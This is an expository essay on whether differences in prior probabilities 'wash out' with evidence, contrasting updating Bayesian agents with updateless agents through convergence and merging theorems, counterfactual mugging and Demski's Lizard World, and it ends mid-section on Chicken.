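# When priors fail to wash out for agents who update

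## What it means for a prior to wash out

Bayesian statistics and decision theory represent an agent's opinions as probabilities. The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before receiving some evidence, and its *posterior* is the set it holds afterwards. Two agents can start with very different priors, because the theory requires only that each agent's probabilities fit together coherently. Critics complain that this makes the theory too subjective to account for the objectivity of science. In *Essays on Learning and Induction*, Nielsen (2019) sets out the usual reply that differences between priors "wash out" as the agents gather more shared evidence.

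That reply concerns agents that revise their opinions and act on the revised ones. Since 2009, writers on decision theory have also studied *updateless* agents, which use their prior to choose a whole plan and follow it whatever they later observe. A common criticism is that these agents' priors never wash out.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Take a bent coin whose chance of heads, θ, nobody knows. The agent's prior spreads probability over the values θ might have, from 0 to 1. The agent then tosses the coin n times and sees s heads. Each value of θ gives that run of tosses a probability, θ^s(1 − θ)^(n−s), which statisticians call the *likelihood*. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

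posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × θ^s(1 − θ)^(n−s)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; a final rescaling makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the general form that Nielsen uses, an agent that learns E changes its probability for any proposition A to P(A and E) / P(E). Statisticians call this step *conditioning* on E. The fraction is undefined when P(E) is zero, so an agent cannot condition on something to which it gave zero probability.

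An agent might start out thinking a coin is a million times likelier to be fair than to have a 0.7 probability of heads. Seven heads in ten tosses are about 2.3 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, so the agent would still heavily favour the fair coin. Seven hundred heads in a thousand tosses are more than 10^35 times as probable, so its starting opinion would make no practical difference. The prior fades because it enters the calculation once, as a fixed factor, while the ratio of likelihoods keeps growing. But an agent that gave the 0.7 coin a probability of exactly zero would never change its mind, since zero times any ratio is still zero.

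If the prior is a Beta distribution, the agent can update it by counting heads and tails. A Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1), so multiplying by the likelihood adds the number of heads to a and the number of tails to b. In a worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Conjugate priors* (2022), a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), becomes Beta(9, 5) after 8 heads and 4 tails. The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution, a/(a + b), is also the probability the agent gives to heads on the next toss.

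Two agents watch the same coin. One starts from the flat prior, and the other from Beta(20, 2), a strong opinion that the coin favours heads.

| Prior | Mean before any toss | After 7 heads in 10 | After 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| Beta(20, 2) | 0.909 | 0.844 | 0.705 |

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share of heads. The prior counts as much as a + b tosses, so Beta(20, 2) counts as much as 22. It carries 69 percent of the weight after ten real tosses and about 2 percent after a thousand. The gap of 0.005 that then remains between the agents is roughly a third of the standard deviation of either agent's posterior, so they disagree by less than either one's own uncertainty about the coin.

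### Three meanings of "washing out"

In the coin example everything converges together, which makes it easy to miss that people use the phrase for three different results.

In one sense, a prior washes out when the posterior is *consistent*. This means that if the data come from a certain value of θ, the posterior concentrates in smaller and smaller intervals around that value as data accumulate. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives the exact condition for the coin, which is that the prior must put positive probability on every open interval around the true θ. Both priors in the table satisfy this for every θ between 0 and 1.

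A prior can also wash out in the sense that two agents come to make the same predictions, which is known as *merging*. Merging compares the agents with each other, not directly with the truth. Theorems guarantee it when the agents agree beforehand about which events have probability zero. But merging can occur without consistency. Suppose two agents are both certain that a coin does not favour heads, so each spreads its prior over chances of heads from 0 to 0.5, though in different ways. If the real chance is 0.7, both posteriors concentrate near 0.5. The agents' forecasts for the next toss move closer together, but neither agent's forecast reaches 0.7.

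In the remaining sense, a prior washes out when the agents choose the same act. Suppose both agents in the table can buy a ticket that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the next toss lands heads. Before any tosses, the agent with the flat prior turns it down and the other buys it. After ten tosses both buy, so the difference in priors no longer affects this decision, even though one agent puts the chance of heads at 0.667 and the other at 0.844.

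Agents with nearly the same beliefs can also act differently. After a thousand tosses the two agents' beliefs are nearly the same, but if the ticket costs 70.2 cents, one agent buys and the other declines. This matters little for a single ticket, which the agents value within half a cent of each other, but for a million tickets their valuations differ by about $4,900. Whether a remaining disagreement in belief matters therefore depends on the choice the agents face, and a result about beliefs does not by itself establish how they will act.

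### Updating and updateless agents

An *updating agent* conditions on what it observes and then picks the act with the highest expected utility under its posterior, which is the act whose possible outcomes are best on average, weighted by the probabilities the agent now assigns them. The two most familiar decision theories both describe such agents. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what they would be evidence for.

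An *updateless agent* chooses a *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns an act to every history of observations the agent might meet. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and follows it whatever it observes. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the forum where much of this work first appeared, credits the idea to Wei Dai, who published it there in 2009. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a procedure. For every policy f, the agent adds up the utility U(E) of each way E that things might go, weighted by the probability M(f, E) of E if the agent follows f:

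EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The agent keeps the policy f* with the largest total. When it observes X, it looks up f*(X) and does that, without calculating any more expected utilities.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, for example by following the policy "Buy the 60-cent ticket if at least six of the ten tosses land heads." On ordinary problems, updateless and updating agents behave identically, as LessWrong notes. When the payoff after an observation depends only on the act the agent takes after that observation, a policy's expected utility is a sum with one term for each observation. Each term is the prior probability of the observation multiplied by the expected utility of the act under the posterior. That probability is the same for every act the agent could take after the observation, so it doesn't affect which act is best. The best policy therefore consists of the acts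 an updating agent would choose.

The split fails when there are *cross-branch payoffs*. A *branch* is one way the world might go according to the prior, and a cross-branch payoff is one the agent receives in one branch because of what it does, or would do, in another. LessWrong's entry gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and lets it choose between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other side of the coin, chooses differently. An agent following an early version of Dai's theory, which picked acts one at a time, could settle on $10 if its prior led it to expect its counterpart to choose $10, whereas an agent that picks the whole policy at once always takes the $20.

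### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) gives the standard case in which the two kinds of agent choose differently. Omega, a stock character in these puzzles, is perfectly honest and predicts people's choices without error. It tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, provided you would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, so Omega asks you for the $100.

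Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays. An updating agent has seen tails, so its probability for heads is now zero and the $10,000 has dropped out of its calculation. It compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses.

Nesov rules out the obvious reasons an updating agent might still pay. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it can't commit itself in advance by signing a contract that fines it $1,000 for refusing. Omega won't come back, so the agent has no reputation to protect. The refusal also depends on the agent giving no probability to being the simulation Omega runs to predict it. An agent that took that possibility seriously might pay.

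People disagree about what a rational agent should do. LessWrong reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that most people say yes when Omega regularly makes such offers, while Nesov points out that the maxim "rationalists should win" could support keeping the money. Whichever answer is right, the case is useful for thinking about priors. To see why, let the agent's prior probability of heads vary, and call it p. Paying is then the better policy whenever $10,000 × p is more than $100 × (1 − p), so p must be above 1/101, or about 1 percent.

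Suppose two updateless agents, one with p = 0.5 and the other with p = 0.005, both see the coin land tails. Both can correctly say which side is up, so they have no error about the toss for further evidence to correct. Yet the first agent pays and the second refuses, solely because their priors differed. Two updating agents with these priors would both refuse, as would any other updating agent that had given tails some chance.

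This dependence can do harm if the prior was bad. If the coin is fair, the agent's policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. But if the coin lands heads only once in a thousand tosses and the agent wrongly thought it fair, the same policy loses about $90 on average, and seeing tails doesn't stop the agent from paying.

### The two claims

We first test the claim that priors stop mattering as agents update. In *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, Stewart and Nielsen summarise it as the view that initial subjectivity is "of mere transient significance". Diaconis and Freedman accept a restricted version, that the data will swamp the details of the prior in smooth problems with few unknowns.

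The second claim is that the priors of updateless agents do not wash out. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (UDT is updateless decision theory), Wyeth (2025) expects reasonable priors to reach agreement in practice, but says that updatelessness "throws that argument out the window". In a later essay, *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025), he says of an updateless agent that "its prior never washes out". Demski (2024) raises a related worry in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, that such an agent does not learn by default. He illustrates it with an Omega that returns every week to collect on the same toss.

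The first claim usually rests on theorems about consistency and merging, which concern beliefs and predictions. The complaint against updateless agents, however, is about what they do. In the mugging case, these agents can have entirely accurate beliefs about the coin and still act on the prior. To show that updating agents are better protected, we would need to show that their actions, as well as their beliefs, stop depending on their priors.

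## The case that data overwhelm the prior

In July 1959 the statistician Leonard Savage told a meeting in London that subjective probability, properly used, makes statistics less subjective. His lecture opens *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962). Savage defined a person's probability for an event by the odds that person would barely be willing to offer on it. The person must also be coherent, meaning they never accept a combination of bets that is sure to lose money.

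Savage answered the complaint that personal probability is too subjective for science by arguing that whatever objectivity scientists enjoy in practice comes from "the tendency of diverse opinions to converge toward one another" as evidence builds up. He also thought that statisticians could not do without priors. He returned to admissible procedures in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972). A procedure is admissible if no other procedure does at least as well in every case and better in some. Savage wrote that careful study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities.

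Savage added that the convergence is not uniform, so no fixed amount of evidence makes every opinion agree. An agent with a Beta(20000, 2000) prior for the bent coin starts with the same mean as the Beta(20, 2) agent, 0.909, but its prior counts as much as 22,000 tosses. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, it still gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.90. Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician of the previous generation, had argued that if priors stop mattering in large samples, statisticians should be able to draw valid conclusions from the data alone. Savage thought this was a mistake. Some priors still disagree after any sample, so a defender of washout has to say which priors the data overwhelm.

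### Weighing a potato

Savage answers with the example of a potato you are holding. You have some prior density α(λ) for its weight λ, and although you would struggle to write it down, you can probably say that it changes by at most a few percent across any 10-gram interval between 100 and 300 grams. For example, if someone told you that the weight was either 146 or 147 grams, you would bet on either at close to even odds. You can probably also say that the density is nowhere as much as, say, 1,000 times its smallest value between 100 and 300 grams.

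You now put the potato on a balance whose errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and it reads 174.3. By Bayes' rule,

posterior(λ) ∝ α(λ) × φ(174.3 − λ)

where φ is the normal curve. Almost all of that curve lies within 5 grams of the reading. Inside this window α is nearly constant, so it multiplies every value by about the same number and drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Outside the window the normal curve has less than a millionth of its area. Even if the prior density out there is 1,000 times what it is inside, the posterior probability of a weight outside the window stays below one in a thousand. Your posterior is therefore very nearly a normal distribution centred on 174.3 with a standard deviation of 1, and so is that of anyone else whose prior meets the two conditions.

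The conditions can fail if, for example, you weighed a potato yesterday and think this is probably the same one, because your prior then has a sharp peak at yesterday's reading. If the peak is close to 174.3 grams, the prior is not nearly constant there, and if it is 4 or 5 grams away, the prior may be too large in the tails. Savage stressed that whether the conditions hold depends on empirical facts about you and the potato.

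Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage developed the idea in 1963 under the name *stable estimation*. *Stable Decision Problems* (Kadane and Chuang, 1976) describes it as a case in which the likelihood has a peak sharp enough to dominate the prior, so that a range of priors lead to similar posteriors. Whether this happens depends on the likelihood the agent actually gets, and a large sample does not guarantee it. Savage gave an example with 200 observations from a double exponential distribution, whose log-likelihood falls in proportion to the total distance between the proposed centre and the observations. If 100 observations lie below −1 and 100 lie above +1, moving the centre between −1 and +1 brings it closer to half the observations and takes it away from the other half by the same amount, so the total distance does not change. The likelihood is therefore flat from −1 to +1, and the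 posterior keeps the shape of the prior there. Samples like this are very rare, and the limit theorems give conditions under which the posterior almost always becomes sharp as data accumulate.

### Convergence on the truth

Joseph Doob published the most general of these theorems in 1949. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, fixed by a parameter θ, and that different values of θ give different distributions. For any prior, the posterior is then consistent at every value of θ outside some *null set*, a set to which the prior gives probability zero. The proof in *Bayes Procedures*, a chapter of Aad van der Vaart's textbook on asymptotic statistics, takes the agent's point of view, in which θ is drawn from the prior and the data are then drawn using that θ.

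From its own point of view, the agent cannot expect its opinion to move in any particular direction. An agent with a flat prior on the bent coin gives heads a probability of 1/2. After one toss this becomes 2/3 if the coin lands heads and 1/3 if it lands tails, and since the agent thinks these results equally likely, the average is still 1/2. The agent's successive probabilities form a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges to a limit with probability one. If it kept swinging between 0.3 and 0.6, for example, a gambler could profit from a fair game by repeatedly buying at 0.3 and selling at 0.6.

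The posterior probability of any set of parameter values is a martingale of this kind. Its limit is the probability the agent would give that set after seeing the whole infinite sequence of data. That sequence determines θ, because the long-run frequency of each outcome equals its true probability, by the law of large numbers, and only one value of θ gives those probabilities. The limit is therefore 1 if the set contains the true value and 0 if it does not.

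Doob's theorem needs almost no conditions, but it leaves open whether an agent converges on the truth when the truth lies in the null set. For the agent who is certain that the coin does not favour heads, the null set includes every bias above 0.5. *Bayes Procedures* warns that null sets can be "quite large". It is disputed whether an agent's own certainty of converging should reassure anyone.

For smooth families of distributions with finitely many parameters, the posterior is consistent at θ if and only if θ is in the *support* of the prior, the smallest closed set with prior probability one. Diaconis and Freedman credit this result to David Freedman (1963) and Lorraine Schwartz (1965). It extends the condition already given for the coin, since θ is in the support exactly when every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability. The "only if" half is immediate, because conditioning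 never raises a probability of zero.

The other half follows from a theorem by Schwartz, which Kleijn (2017) states with two conditions in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*. First, there must be statistical tests that, given enough data, reliably distinguish the true distribution from every distribution outside a given neighbourhood of it. Second, for every δ above zero, the prior must give positive probability to the set of distributions whose *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth is below δ. This divergence is the average amount, per observation, by which the log-likelihood of the true distribution exceeds that of the other distribution.

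The proof compares the exponential rates at which two groups of hypotheses lose likelihood. The tests guarantee some such rate for distant hypotheses. Hypotheses very close to the truth also lose likelihood, but as slowly as one likes if δ is small enough. The prior contributes a fixed ratio between the two groups, which the difference in rates eventually overcomes.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a one in a million chance that a coin's probability of landing heads is between 0.69 and 0.71, and otherwise expects it to be 0.6 or less. The coin then lands heads 700 times in 1,000. The likelihood of a bias of 0.7 is at least e^21.6, or about 2.4 billion, times that of any bias of 0.6 or less, and at most about 1.3 times that of any other bias in the narrow interval. After updating, the agent gives odds of more than 1,800 to 1 in favour of that interval.

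Schwartz's theorem is about Bayesian agents, but the tests in it are not Bayesian. Kleijn proves that, up to null sets, the posterior comes to separate two groups of hypotheses exactly when some test can separate them. Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008) makes the related point that the usual assumptions behind consistency would let non-Bayesian methods converge too. This supports the view that data overwhelm priors, because it means that the information that produces convergence is in the data. The restriction to finitely many parameters is essential, though. Freedman also built priors for infinite-dimensional problems that have the truth in their support and still lead the agent to a falsehood.

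### Convergence between agents

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central theorem on merging in 1962. Two agents watch the same endless stream of observations, and they assign probabilities, P and Q, to everything that might appear in it. The theorem requires Q to be *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, which means that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. It does not involve parameters or require independent draws.

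The agents' disagreement after n observations is the *total variation distance* between their forecasts, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same future event. The event could concern only the next observation, or it could concern the whole stream, such as the long-run share of heads exceeding 0.7. Blackwell and Dubins showed that this distance shrinks to zero with probability one according to Q. If the agents' probabilities are mutually absolutely continuous, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same events, both agents are certain that their forecasts will merge.

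The proof, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents it, follows the ratio of the probabilities that the two agents gave to the data so far:

Zₙ = Q(first n observations) / P(first n observations)

According to P, this ratio is a martingale, so it converges to some limit Z. Absolute continuity guarantees that, with probability one according to Q, the limit is finite and greater than zero. The ratio of the probabilities that Q and P give to the rest of the stream is then Z/Zₙ, which approaches 1. Once the ratio for the past has stopped moving, the agents must be giving nearly the same probabilities to what is still to come. The distance between them is

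dₙ = E[|Z − Zₙ|] / (2Zₙ)

where the expectation is P's, given the first n observations.

QuantEcon simulates a sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior, who watch tosses of a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads. At the start they give heads probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89, and the total variation distance between their forecasts of all future tosses is 0.99. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about 0.01. The total variation distance has fallen to 0.23, which is still much larger because it also covers events that depend on the exact long-run frequency. The optimist gave the observed tosses about 76 times the probability the sceptic did, and further tosses hardly change this ratio (Zₙ settles near 1/76).

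Merging depends on which agent's probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to the other's. Suppose Q's prior is uniform over coin biases from 0 to 0.5, and P's is uniform from 0 to 1. Q rules out everything P rules out, so Q's probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to P's, and Q is certain that the two will merge. P is not certain, because it gives probability one half to a bias above 0.5, in which case its own posterior will follow the data while Q's concentrates near 0.5. Merging can fail completely when each agent is certain of something the other rules out. If one is certain that the bias is 0.5 and the other that it is 0.7, the total variation distance between them stays at 1, because they disagree completely about the long-run frequency and both give every finite run of tosses a positive probability. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell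 to Bayesian Decision Theory*, mentions the exception in brackets, writing that rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree, given enough common data.

Strictly, the theorem does not cover the simulated coin. Both agents give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, as they do to any other exact value, so that coin's tosses lie in a null set for both of them. The agents do merge on this coin, but that follows from another theorem.

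### The shape of the final opinion

Savage's potato had an accurate balance. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which Pierre-Simon Laplace discovered in an early form, shows that a large enough sample can take the balance's place. In the version in *Bayes Procedures*, the data are independent draws from a distribution with a true parameter θ₀. Four conditions apply:

- The probabilities of the data vary smoothly with θ near θ₀.
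- The *Fisher information* I, which measures how sharply one observation discriminates between neighbouring values of θ, is not zero. (With several parameters it is a matrix, which must have an inverse.)
- Tests can tell θ₀ from values a fixed distance away.
- The prior has a density that is continuous and positive at θ₀.

The total variation distance between the posterior and a normal distribution then goes to zero. The normal distribution is centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that gives the data the highest probability, and has variance 1/(nI), so neither its centre nor its variance depends on the prior.

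The proof works by writing θ as θ₀ + h/√n, where θ₀ is the truth and n is the sample size, and studying h. As n grows, a fixed range of h corresponds to an ever narrower range of θ around θ₀. A continuous prior density is almost constant over a narrow enough range, so it cancels as it did for the potato. Near its peak the log-likelihood is close to a quadratic, so the likelihood is close to a normal curve. The tests ensure that values of θ farther away contribute almost nothing. Savage's agent had to check that its prior was nearly flat at the scale of the balance's errors, but here the scale shrinks as n grows, so every continuous prior eventually becomes nearly flat over it.

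For the coin, the maximum likelihood estimate is the observed share of heads, and I is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the approximating normal distribution has a mean of 0.700 and a standard deviation of 0.0145. The agent with the flat prior has a posterior mean of 0.700 and a standard deviation of 0.0145, and the agent with the Beta(20, 2) prior has a posterior mean of 0.705 and a standard deviation of 0.0143. *Bayes Procedures* says it is as if prior beliefs "are erased (or corrected) by the observations".

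The theorem also gives the agents' statements of uncertainty a meaning that does not depend on their priors. Kleijn notes that in smooth problems of this kind, an interval with 95 percent posterior probability also serves, in large samples, as a 95 percent confidence interval. If many agents each took a fresh sample and computed such an interval, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the truth, whichever smooth prior they had used. These results can fail when the prior is not smooth. For example, an agent that considers only biases of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will never converge on a true bias of 0.65.

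### From beliefs to decisions

Closeness in total variation also limits how differently two updating agents can act, as long as their stakes are bounded. Suppose they share a utility function with values between 0 and B, and their posteriors are within d of each other. Their expected utilities for any act then differ by at most B × d. If one agent lets the other choose for it, it loses at most 2 × B × d by its own estimate, because the other may undervalue the act it would have picked by up to B × d and overvalue the act chosen instead by up to the same amount. With stakes of $100 and a distance of 0.01, the loss is at most $2.

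The bound holds for large stakes too, but more data are needed to make the possible loss small. If the share of heads stays at 0.7, the $4,900 gap between the two coin-watching agents' valuations of a million tickets shrinks to about $5 after a million tosses. *Bayes Procedures* gives a related result for agents who must report an estimate. If the penalty is symmetric and grows no faster than some power of the error, and the prior has tails thin enough for that penalty, the best estimate under the posterior has the same large-sample distribution as the maximum likelihood estimate.

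Kadane and Chuang ask when small errors in an agent's opinion or loss function lead only to small losses. If the loss has no upper limit, even a tiny error in opinion can lead to a substantial loss. For example, suppose an agent must estimate a quantity that could be any real number, and its loss is the square of its error. Moving a probability of 1/n to the value n changes the agent's opinion as little as we like if n is large enough. But the best estimate is the mean, which still shifts by about 1, so acting on the old opinion adds about 1 to the expected loss. Kadane and Chuang show that the problem disappears when the loss is bounded and varies continuously with the unknown quantity, or when the loss is squared error and the agent knows that the quantity lies within fixed bounds.

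### What the theorems assume

Where the theorems apply, an updating agent with an unlucky prior ends up believing and doing nearly what it would have with a better one. The theorems rest on five assumptions, which later sections test.

- **Finite dimension.** The support result and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem apply to models with a fixed, finite number of unknowns. Doob's theorem and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem do not need this.
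- **Identification.** Different parameter values must give the data different probabilities, or even an infinite sample could not tell them apart. Merging of forecasts does not need this, since it concerns only what the agents will observe.
- **Shared null sets.** Two agents are both certain to merge only if they rule out the same events. For convergence on the truth, the prior must not have ruled out the truth or its neighbourhood.
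- **Repeated observation.** The theorems about parameters use independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Blackwell and Dubins allow almost any process, but both agents must keep watching the same stream.
- **Unlimited time.** All four theorems describe a limit and set no date by which the agent will be close to it. Stable estimation does apply to a finite sample, but the agent has to check the likelihood it has actually received.

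## The case that updateless agents never get this correction

An updating agent with a bad prior makes worse choices until evidence corrects its beliefs. The objection to updateless agents is that they keep making worse choices. This objection applies only when an agent's acts in one branch affect its payoffs in another, because otherwise updating and updateless agents with the same prior choose the same acts.

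### Where the two agents choose alike

Let P be the prior, w one complete way the world might go, and h(w) the history of observations the agent would meet in w. Suppose the agent's payoff in w depends only on w and on what the agent does in w. A policy f, which assigns the act f(h) to each history h, then has the expected utility

V(f) = Σ P(w) × u(f(h(w)), w)

where the sum runs over every w. Now group the worlds by the history they produce. In a group with positive probability, P(w) equals P(h) × P(w | h), so the sum becomes

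V(f) = Σ P(h) × [Σ P(w | h) × u(f(h), w)]

with the outer sum over histories and the inner one over the worlds that share a history. The bracket is the expected utility of the act f(h) under the posterior, which is what an updating agent maximises after observing h. Each act appears in only one term of the outer sum, with a fixed weight, so a policy is best under the prior exactly when, at every history of positive probability, it prescribes an act that is best under the posterior. Histories of probability zero add nothing to the sum. The updateless agent can do anything there, and the updating agent has no posterior to act on.

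An example from *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew 2019) supplies numbers for the formula. A meteorologist is 60 percent confident that a hurricane has struck Panama City, 20 percent Pensacola, 15 percent Mobile and 5 percent Biloxi. A friend is about to tell her whether it struck Florida, where the first two towns are. Suppose she can send one truck of supplies, which is useful only in the right town. When she plans ahead, sending it to Panama City if the friend says "Florida" contributes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 to the value of her policy, and sending it to Pensacola contributes 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. If she waits for the call and updates, she compares 0.75 with 0.25 and makes the same choice, Panama City.

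The result extends to agents that act many times. If an agent could do better after some history by changing its remaining acts, the change would affect only the branches that pass through that history, so it would raise the policy's value under the prior by the gain times the probability of reaching that history. A policy that is already best under the prior can't be improved this way.

Economists routinely rely on this equivalence. Hanany and Klibanoff define *dynamic consistency* as the requirement that an agent's later preferences respect its earlier contingent plans, and they regard it as the main justification for Bayesian updating. Pettigrew presents a related theorem, which he credits to Savage, I. J. Good and Peter Brown. It concerns an agent that will face a decision after learning something. According to its prior, the agent does at least as well by conditioning as by revising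 its opinions under any other fixed rule, and for some decisions it does strictly better. Pettigrew scores a rule in each world only by the option the agent takes in that world, so the theorem assumes that there are no cross-branch payoffs.

In problems of this kind, an updateless agent gets all the correction that an updating agent gets. It also shares every failure, so a prior that permanently misleads an updating agent will permanently mislead an updateless one too.

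### What a cross-branch payoff changes

Suppose now that an act in branch B costs the agent c there and brings it a gain of g in branch A. The act appears in two terms of the sum, so the agent can no longer settle each term separately. The act adds

P(A) × g − P(B) × c

to the value of the policy, and it is worth including when P(A)/P(B) is greater than c/g. An updating agent in B has ruled out A, so it ignores g. An updateless agent keeps to the ratio P(A)/P(B) it began with, and no observation changes it.

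In counterfactual mugging, c/g is 1/100, so the threshold for the prior probability of heads is 1/101. An updateless agent whose prior is above this threshold still pays, however much more evidence it gathers that the coin landed tails.

Defenders of updateless theories see this as a strength. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who can read an agent's source code and predict its behaviour. The researcher has a virus that would cost both of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it, but will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. An agent that follows causal decision theory would pay once the virus was out, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the researcher releases it. The researcher doesn't release it if the agent's policy is to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein argue that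 when selecting policies and conditioning on observations lead to different choices, the agent that selects policies does better, because it can imitate the other agent but the other agent can't imitate it.

"Ahead" here means ahead on average, weighted by the prior. The prior matters if the researcher might be reckless and release the virus without predicting anything. If the agent gives this possibility probability r, refusing costs $150 million with probability r, while paying costs $100 million in either case, so refusing is the better policy when r is below two thirds. An updateless agent with r = 0.1 therefore refuses. When the virus arrives, the agent can work out that the researcher must be reckless, because a cautious one would have foreseen the refusal, but it still refuses and loses $50 million more than if it had paid. If one such researcher in ten really is reckless, refusing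 is still the better policy despite this loss. If nine in ten are, refusing costs $135 million on average, compared with $100 million for paying, but the agent still refuses after seeing the virus.

Abram Demski, who is broadly sympathetic to updateless theories, counts their dependence on the prior against them. In *coherent care*, a decision problem can query an agent at several points. UDT gives the best average result on every problem whose observations are calibrated, meaning that the agent's probabilities match what would really happen. But the problem specifies only the agent's present opinions, so the agent must supply the prior itself, which Demski calls "a real cost of UDT". Causal and evidential decision theory can work from the present opinions alone.

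Demski disagrees with philosophers who would say that one theory identifies the best policy and the other the best act, so the two never really conflict. He thinks of an agent as many decisions with a shared purpose, so advice that sets those decisions against one another is bad for the agent as a whole. If he is right, we can't excuse an updateless agent's reliance on its prior by saying that the two theories answer different questions.

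### The same coin every week

In a single counterfactual mugging, the agent loses $100 once. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* removes that limit by having Omega return every week, forever, to ask for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 each week that the agent would have paid on tails.

Suppose the agent values money in proportion to its amount and discounts each week by a factor γ, slightly below 1. With a prior of one half, a policy of paying for the first k weeks and then stopping is worth

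$4,950 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(k−1))

Each further week adds something, so the agent pays for as long as Omega keeps asking. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 to benefit a branch it knows did not happen. Demski suspects that many readers who would pay the first time will feel foolish by then. For those who don't, he offers a version in which Omega uses a digit of a mathematical constant instead of the coin. That digit could never have been different, so the branch that would have benefited was never possible.

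Repetition alone does not show that the agent has made a mistake. If the coin was fair, the agent has lost a good bet, and the bet is as good in the hundredth week as in the first. The example is a stronger objection when the prior is wrong, because the agent then loses about $90 on average every week by treating a coin that wins once in a thousand tosses as fair. An updating agent's losses from a wrong opinion about a coin usually shrink as the tosses accumulate.

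### Lizard World

So far the agent's prior has covered only the situation in front of it. Demski points out that writers who say UDT "accepts counterfactual muggings" assume this too, since they take the prior to be the probabilities in the story, with nothing else that bears on the choice. A real agent has to learn what situation it is in, so it must start from a broad prior that includes many other possibilities.

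One of them might be Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updating agent would. Demski gives the agent a prior probability of one half of ending up there and one half of ending up on Earth, where Omega is waiting with the coin. If Lizard World has probability q and its reward is R, a policy of paying Omega gains $4,950 × (1 − q) on average and forfeits R × q. At q = 1/2, any reward above $4,950 makes refusing the better policy. The agent would then refuse Omega even on Earth, when it is certain that there are no lizards, because its policy was chosen partly for the reward in Lizard World.

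Making Lizard World improbable increases the reward needed to sway the agent, but doesn't remove the problem. At a probability of one in a million, the reward has to exceed about $4.95 billion. An agent with unbounded utility may well have a prior that includes rewards of that size, particularly if it starts from something like the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. The agent also behaves like an updating one only because the lizards happen to reward updating. If they rewarded some other behavior, such as walking backwards on Earth, the agent would do that instead. Demski concludes that UDT with a broad prior will probably not learn, because some strange hypothesis in the prior will determine its behavior.

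An obvious answer is that Lizard World perhaps has a counterpart, with lizards who detest updating, and the two cancel. Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* had already discussed a similar answer in the comments. One proposed No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent thinks it will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is the better policy only when q is below about 0.33. Another commenter replied that a being with the opposite tastes to No-mega's is about as likely to exist, so the two roughly cancel. But whether the two kinds of lizard cancel depends on the agent's prior. If one kind is more probable than the other by one in a million, and the rewards run to billions, the difference still decides what the agent does on Earth, and nothing it sees there can even the two out.

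Demski attributes the best reply to his own argument to an imagined critic. The critic says that an updateless agent departs from the best play within its own branch only when it has a good reason, which is a larger expected gain elsewhere, so demanding that it learn means demanding that it ignore good reasons. Demski answers that a "prior reason" is not the same as a good reason. The critic's argument works if the prior describes the world well. A decision problem can stipulate that it does, but an agent can't. The critic then says that an agent must trust its own prior, since that is the most accurate description of the world it can give. Demski thinks this doesn't follow so quickly, because Alice can believe that her opinions next year will be more accurate than her present ones without knowing what they will be. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the matter, because under Alice's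 prior the best use of next year's opinions may still be to disregard them when Omega calls.

### Which evidence the agent can still use

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, describes the choice between updating and not updating as a trade-off. An agent that bases its actions on what it learns can adapt them to the world, but other agents who foresee this can exploit it. His main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

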